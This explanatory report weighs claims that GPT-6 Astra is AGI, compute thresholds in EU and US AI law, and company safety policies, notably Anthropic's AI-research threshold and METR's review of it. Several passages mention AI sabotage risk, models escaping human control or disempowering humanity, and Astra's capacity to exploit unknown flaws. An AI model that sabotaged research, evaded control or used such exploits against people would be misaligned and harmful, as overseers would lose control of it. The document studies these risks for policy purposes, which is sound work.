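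Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought AGI had no stable definition to test against. She noted that OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. In her view AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She concluded that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI. Her argument seems to support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say whether it has.

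Reliability is a more practical worry. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work alone on tasks for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. An employer would probably care more about the second figure. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that when he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify, it succeeded, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". Because he used a different model, his experience is not evidence about Astra.

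### Who moved the goalposts

Companies accuse sceptics of raising the standard for AGI whenever a machine meets it, while sceptics accuse companies of lowering it to suit their products. Both accusations are partly true. Musser writes that researchers used to revise the distinction between people and machines after each advance, such as computer victories at chess and Go, but that the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

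Forrester makes the first accusation against Marcus. Hours after Huang's post, Marcus complained that it offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", then pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester objects that Marcus had also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a well-educated adult, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

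The dates count against the charge that Marcus moved the goalposts. He and Brundage published their list 20 months before Astra and ten months before the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But Forrester is right about the level of ability the list demands. Three of the ten tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a system must complete at least one of them to score eight, which almost no well-educated adult could do. The list is a fair basis for a bet about how far AI will advance, but a poor test of whether a machine is as capable as an ordinary person.

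ARC Prize openly replaces its tests as models solve them. It is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Its definition of AGI has not changed, and it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. But a test of self-improvement would not measure the gap between AI and ordinary human ability, because most people cannot redesign their own minds.

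The evidence that companies have lowered the standard for AGI is strongest in Huang's case, since he set a $1 billion test in March and ignored it in September. OpenAI's case is less clear. Under its Charter, AGI must still outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Brockman offered no evidence that Astra did. Altman had wanted an AGI to keep learning after its release, while Brockman accepted a scratchpad. But these are two people's opinions a year apart, and a scratchpad that works well enough might meet Altman's concern. OpenAI seems to have stopped applying its definition without replacing it. In an earlier podcast, according to Windows Central, Altman admitted that "we never defined" AGI, though the Charter had defined it in 2018.

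A claim that AGI arrived *with Astra* also needs more than a standard that Astra meets. Earlier models have to fall short of it. Few published standards give that result:

| Standard | When AGI arrived |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad competence | By 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to a person's | By February 2026 |
| Huang in March: able to create a $1 billion company | By March 2026, according to Huang, though without an example |
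| Forrester: the lowest of its four stages | September 2026, with Astra |
| ARC Prize: able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not yet shown |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of their ten tasks | Not yet, according to Halperin |

Astra is the first AGI only under Forrester's definition. Under the looser standards, it is a better version of something that already existed. Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since a machine that had really crossed the threshold would end the argument. That doesn't follow, because Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

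### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already questioned whether it mattered if AGI had arrived. They published *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, after the economist Tyler Cowen called o3 an AGI. They define a milestone as an event that should change what people do. The first nuclear explosion was one, because anyone could see that the bomb worked and its military importance was immediate. They argue that AGI will have no such moment, and that a company's declaration of AGI gives customers and governments no new reason to act, because no level of ability causes sudden effects by itself. Businesses first have to find uses for a new system, build products around it, retrain staff and change how they work, which can take decades.

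They also separate capability from power. However capable a system is, how much harm it can cause depends on what people let it control. On this view, governments and companies should pay attention to how people use AI systems, whatever the systems are called.

The main objection is that businesses' slowness to change would do little to delay the intelligence explosion Good described. This supports watching for automated AI research more than watching for AGI, because the explosion could start without a general system. AI research could also be automated gradually. OpenAI said that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, so machines were already doing some of this work before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era.

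The weeks after the September statements mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Given Brockman's answer about the contract, his opinion cost Microsoft nothing. No regulator certified Astra as an AGI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor the European Union requires approval before a model is released. Shares in some of OpenAI's partners rose, but Nvidia's fell. These events show that announcing AGI had little effect, but they are weaker evidence about what reaching it would do, since people disagree about whether Astra had.

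A different label did affect how OpenAI released the model. Before the launch, the company had judged that Astra met the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety policy, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safeguards, gave a small group of organisations access first and blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in the public version, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) and other news reports. On the day Huang announced AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

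## What laws use as thresholds instead of AGI

No regulator ruled on whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, and such a ruling would have had no legal effect under the main AI laws. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have mostly avoided the term. They decide which companies have duties mainly by how much computation was used to train a model. Three American states also consider the company's revenue.

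Computation and revenue are proxy thresholds, measurable quantities that stand in for the property a rule is meant to address. Lawmakers are worried about models capable enough to cause serious harm. Harm is hard to measure in advance, so they use quantities that are easy to count, such as training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need more than 300 years to do 10²⁵ of them. Developers do that many in months by running thousands of chips at once.

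### The European Union's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a category called the "general-purpose AI model". The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

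Like most definitions of AGI, this one combines breadth with a level of performance. But it requires only competence, with no comparison to humans. Any AGI that ran as a single model would presumably qualify, along with many models that nobody calls AGI.

Companies could still dispute what "significant generality" means, so the European Commission included a compute threshold in guidelines it published in July 2025. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP and then raised the figure tenfold, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick.

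The number is only a guide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above it may not qualify as general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and that a model below it may still qualify. For example, a system that could only turn text into one style of cartoon might not qualify, however much computation went into it. Providers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data.

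### The presumption of systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act sets heavier duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents, for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 (Commission's consolidated text, July 2026), a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Elsewhere, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard compares models with each other rather than with people, so it rises whenever someone releases a more capable one. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 might not be in 2027, even though its training compute is the same.

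A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. To contest the presumption of systemic risk, the provider then has to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company could try this argument if an expensive training run produced a less capable model than expected. The Commission decides whether to accept it.

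The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Finally, the Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the Act gives it. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Q&A, adds that the list of systemic-risk models may change as society adapts to more advanced AI. As of July 2026, the figure in the Act was still 10²⁵.

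### The American threshold of 10²⁶

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold remained in use in state laws.

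California's SB 53 (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all use training compute to define a "frontier model".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
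| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous year | The same | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Officials recommend updates | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2029 |

In all three states, anyone who trains a frontier model has to publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but its framework has to explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious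 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, which the other two states do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits and safety frameworks start on 1 January 2028. Illinois set the same maximum penalties as New York, which Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

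Generality still plays a small part in these laws. A frontier model must first be a "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition excludes a very large model built only to predict the weather. It probably also excludes many specialised biology models, which Biden's lower threshold would have covered.

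The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue could train the most capable model in the world without becoming a "large" developer. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

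$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

- $C$ is the training compute in FLOP.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes during training.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

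Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama 3.1 is above the EU's guideline for general-purpose models, and it generates language, so it is almost certainly one. It is also at nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk, so Meta would have to meet the heavier duties or rebut the presumption. The Act gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply. But Llama 3.1 is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, because Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach their threshold of 10²⁶.

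The same calculation for two other models gives different results:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training compute | General-purpose in the EU? | Presumed systemic risk in the EU? | Frontier model in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Probably | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Probably | No | No |
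| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Yes | No |

GPT-3 is above the EU's guideline threshold for a general-purpose model, though it is far from AGI by almost anyone's definition. It got only about one in ten five-digit additions right.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion. Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that the model was over the systemic-risk threshold.

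The formula also covers only the main training run. The three state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too, the latter of which trains a model further by rewarding good answers. Leaving out this later training made little difference for a model like Llama 3.1, but reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so the formula's result is now better treated as a minimum than as a total.

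In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model can also become its provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guideline is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an ordinary business adapting the model to answer customers' questions would use far less.

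### How a fixed number drifts

Unlike a term whose definition shifts, a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations always refers to the same amount of computation, but the abilities that developers can get from that computation change.

The main reason is more efficient training. In DeepSeek's own technical report, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests the company ran on both, despite using less than a tenth of the training compute. The EU nevertheless presumes a systemic risk only for Llama. The Commission could designate DeepSeek-V3, but it would first have to notice the model and make a case for designating it, whereas Llama is covered automatically.

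Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. They were quite uncertain about the pace, giving a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month pace continues, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need a tenth as much in a little over two years and about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

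Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with far less computation. The New York legislature tried to deal with this in 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments brought New York's definitions into line with California's, and the final text does not mention distillation. It counts the computation used for the original training run and for any later changes that a developer makes to an existing model. The computation used to train the large model does not seem to count towards the small model's total.

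According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU's guidelines also count a smaller or more efficient version of a general-purpose model as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test. This helps when one company makes both models, but it would be harder to apply to a company that had secretly trained its model on a competitor's answers.

A third problem is that training compute doesn't include the computation a model does when it is used. A model usually gives better answers when it spends longer reasoning about a question. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better at its highest effort setting than at "low". Both settings use the same trained model, so a law based on training compute would treat them identically.

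As computing power gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, more models cross any fixed threshold. The law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP when it was written, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, most models above the threshold would no longer be at the frontier.

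Whether lawmakers should respond by raising or lowering the compute threshold depends on which models they want to cover. They would have to raise it to cover only the few most advanced models, as California's legislature intended. Covering every model that could help someone make a biological weapon would mean lowering it, because developers will need less and less compute to build such a model. California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

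The states are slower than the EU to correct errors in which models their thresholds cover. None of the three state laws lets a developer argue that a model above 10²⁶ operations is harmless, or lets an official add a dangerous model below that threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

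### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

The best argument for using compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can test the model's abilities yet. A company has to reserve chips and plan a budget before training a large model, so it knows roughly how much computation it will use. This lets California's law cover anyone who has started a training run and *intends* to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

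SB 53 also lists what the Department of Technology should look for in a threshold. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well but the third less well. The leading companies have mostly stopped publishing parameter and token counts, so outsiders cannot calculate training compute for their models as easily as they can for Llama 3.1.

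Early measurement matters less for duties that begin at a model's release, because testers can measure its abilities before then. It matters more for duties that must start during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Ability tests also produce more disputes than counts of training operations. Astra's score on ARC Prize's games depended heavily on the set-up, while two people adding up the operations in a training run are unlikely to differ by enough to matter unless the total is close to the threshold.

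How much the errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If the law wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to publish some documents, which the leading companies mostly do already. Missing a dangerous model could be far worse. Compute is therefore better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding whether they are dangerous. The EU's system is closer to this, since a company can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do.

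### Official texts that name AGI or superintelligence

Some official documents do refer to AGI by name. The clearest American example is the annual defence law for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must develop a policy on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies might lead to AGI, and assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it.

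The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604 (2025), would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The missing definition matters little because the law only requires a committee of officials to study the subject. They can consider several kinds of AGI without choosing between them, and no company gains or loses a right if they conclude that one has arrived. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

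Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did write a definition, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced that September. They define "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all of three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
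- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second is closer to many definitions of AGI than to superintelligence, because *matching* people is enough. The third makes danger part of the definition, so a machine that far outperformed every person but could not escape human control would not count as a superintelligence.

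The bill's definition of superintelligence would have little direct effect. Developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give the Department of Energy access to it for testing, and pay at least $1 million a day if they refused or released the system without complying. The definition would matter only for the department's advice to Congress, which would include options for nationalising the technology if superintelligence seemed likely.

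In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Under the definition in the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", could easily be modified to do so, or is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

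Here the definition would decide whether someone had committed a serious crime. Yet its first part is looser than Hawley and Blumenthal's. It omits autonomy and self-modification, and replaces "most domains" with "a broad range". A prosecutor who agreed with Chen and colleagues that AI already has human-level intelligence could argue that the leading AI companies were already breaking the law, while a defence lawyer could cite the much stricter standard of Hendrycks and colleagues.

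The second part of the definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no one can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. A court would apply the bill's full wording rather than a summary, but any wording would have to specify which humans, which tasks and how many of them.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The pause might be easier to enforce, since the bill could define "advanced" by a compute threshold.

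Other members of Congress have concentrated on testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that were on the table in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones:

- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
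- The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast the models' capabilities grow.

None of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe requires officials to find that a model is an AGI or a superintelligence. But officials who wanted to limit the growth of capabilities would still need a way to measure them, and would have to choose tasks and weights as the designers of AGI tests do. The draft also allows limits on the inputs to development, which would probably be easier to enforce.

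On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and communications.

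Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond any human's, but under the order, a federal press release can use the word for any AI, including a spam filter. Existing laws still say "artificial intelligence" because a president cannot amend an Act of Congress by order. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, agencies would promote "Super Intelligence" while prosecutors enforced a ban on "artificial superintelligence".

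The new term has also appeared in diplomacy. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, which Axios called a "super intelligence" dialogue, and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. An unwritten understanding creates no enforceable legal duty. If the two governments did write it down, they would have to define "involved" but not superintelligence, because the promise is about who takes part in a decision and applies however capable the machine is.

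## Company safety rules tied to named capabilities

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model had met a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies, and some American states now require large developers to publish one. Most thresholds in these policies are tied to a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas an older promise by OpenAI depended on AGI.

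### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the promise as one of several arrangements that gave the company good incentives.

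Making the trigger a forecast was sensible, since an offer of help would come too late once the rival had built AGI. But a forecast about a single event is almost impossible to prove right. If the rival puts its own chance of success at 60%, OpenAI puts it at 40%, and the rival succeeds 18 months later, OpenAI's estimate could still have been reasonable, because events with a 40% chance often happen. OpenAI would also need to see the rival's unpublished research to make a good estimate, and the rival would have little reason to share it.

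Even if everyone agreed on the probability, OpenAI would still have to accept that the rival was ahead and that it was "value-aligned", which the Charter does not define. "Success" would mean building AGI, so the gaps in the Charter's definition of AGI would matter here too. And because the Charter called the two-year test only "typical", OpenAI could ask for something more. In practice, nobody could have shown that the condition was met unless OpenAI agreed.

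It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer include it, but the Charter still contained it in June. Altman wrote earlier in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. That view is hard to reconcile with a promise to put OpenAI's resources behind whichever project is in the lead.

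### Three policies that name abilities

A capability threshold is a named dangerous ability that, under a company's safety policy, calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within a year. All three have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, which could start the intelligence explosion that Good described. These are thresholds for AI research:

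| Policy | Threshold | Who decides | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Better security, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |
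| OpenAI, April 2025 version ("Critical" level) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version (first "acceleration" level) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | Internal governance councils | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

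The three companies are concerned about the same capability but set different thresholds for it. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would be well short of its "Critical" level, although it also has a lower threshold. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether doubling counts as "substantially" faster. The requirement to halt development applies at the highest threshold, OpenAI's "Critical" level, so it would take effect last.

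### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, according to the public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

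If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

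Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for entry-level research. But it recommends a similar argument about sabotage for AI systems that people rely on heavily in sensitive work, so the change removed less than it might seem to.

Version 3.0 described the remaining threshold as AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either AI capabilities improving twice as fast or researchers being twice as productive. In April, version 3.1 specified that Anthropic meant capabilities. The company called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

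The two readings are far apart, as Anthropic's own example helps to show:

1. Suppose AI normally improves ninefold in a year, with a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better algorithms.
2. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.
3. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That is three normal years of progress on algorithms in a single year.

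Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast of transformative AI, estimated how much more work researchers would need to do to triple the pace of progress on algorithms in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In a simple model where progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, tripling the pace without more experiments takes nine times as much work. Cotra put the likely range at four to nine times, then raised the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

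On these assumptions, researchers would cross the threshold at about a tenfold speed-up under the reading Anthropic chose, but at a twofold speed-up under the one it rejected. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if the true speed-up were several times smaller, the company would have crossed the threshold under the rejected reading.

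The July version also gives the baseline. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling.

### METR's estimate and the November announcement

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, had doubted Anthropic's assessments for some time. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude to show much about the level of risk.

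In its next public report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more tentative private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

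METR published that review on 5 November, together with a longer study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3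 times.

METR also tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

These numbers do not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The range includes two, and METR did not measure quite what the policy requires. METR used tasks with clear answers, which are only part of what Anthropic calls "aggregate capabilities". Its baseline was the average pace over 19 months, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. The true ratio is below 1.9 if that pace was faster than METR's average, but higher if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, because METR's baseline would then be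 too fast.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had written in a securities filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that filing, adds that the company had not yet found that any current model crossed it.

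On 10 November Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation, which was that the finding rested on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the filing concerned Anthropic's expected progress and the earlier assessment covered only Mythos 5.2.

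The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast, as OpenAI would have had to do under its Charter. Anthropic was better placed to make one because it was forecasting its own research and had years of data. But outsiders could not check the forecast or tell from the filing how far ahead the company was looking.

### What Anthropic then had to do

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Its policy lists these plans for that level of capability:

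- finish ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers in the world
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and faulty training
- test its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their inner workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
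- publish risk reports on its progress, with outside review.

Anthropic had begun some of this work earlier, and had launched the security projects by April. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". It recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry than it sets in its own plans. For example, it says developers should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

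Outside review is the firmest of these duties. Anthropic must get at least one full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has itself crossed the research threshold. On 10 November the company based its finding on expected progress, although it had just judged that its newest released model fell short. Under a strict reading of the rule, Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without triggering this duty. The gap may matter little in practice, because METR had already reviewed the August report voluntarily, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can request a review at any time.

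### Judges, redactions and rewrites

Narrower wording improved the argument. Anthropic, METR and Cotra all discussed the same quantity and disagreed about whether it was a little below or a little above two, whereas people arguing over whether GPT-4 was an AGI could not agree on what to measure. Anthropic has also defined some of its vaguer phrases. One of its weapons thresholds concerns work that would otherwise require one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes give hundreds as an example of a small number. They also set the comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the standard won't rise as people get used to better models.

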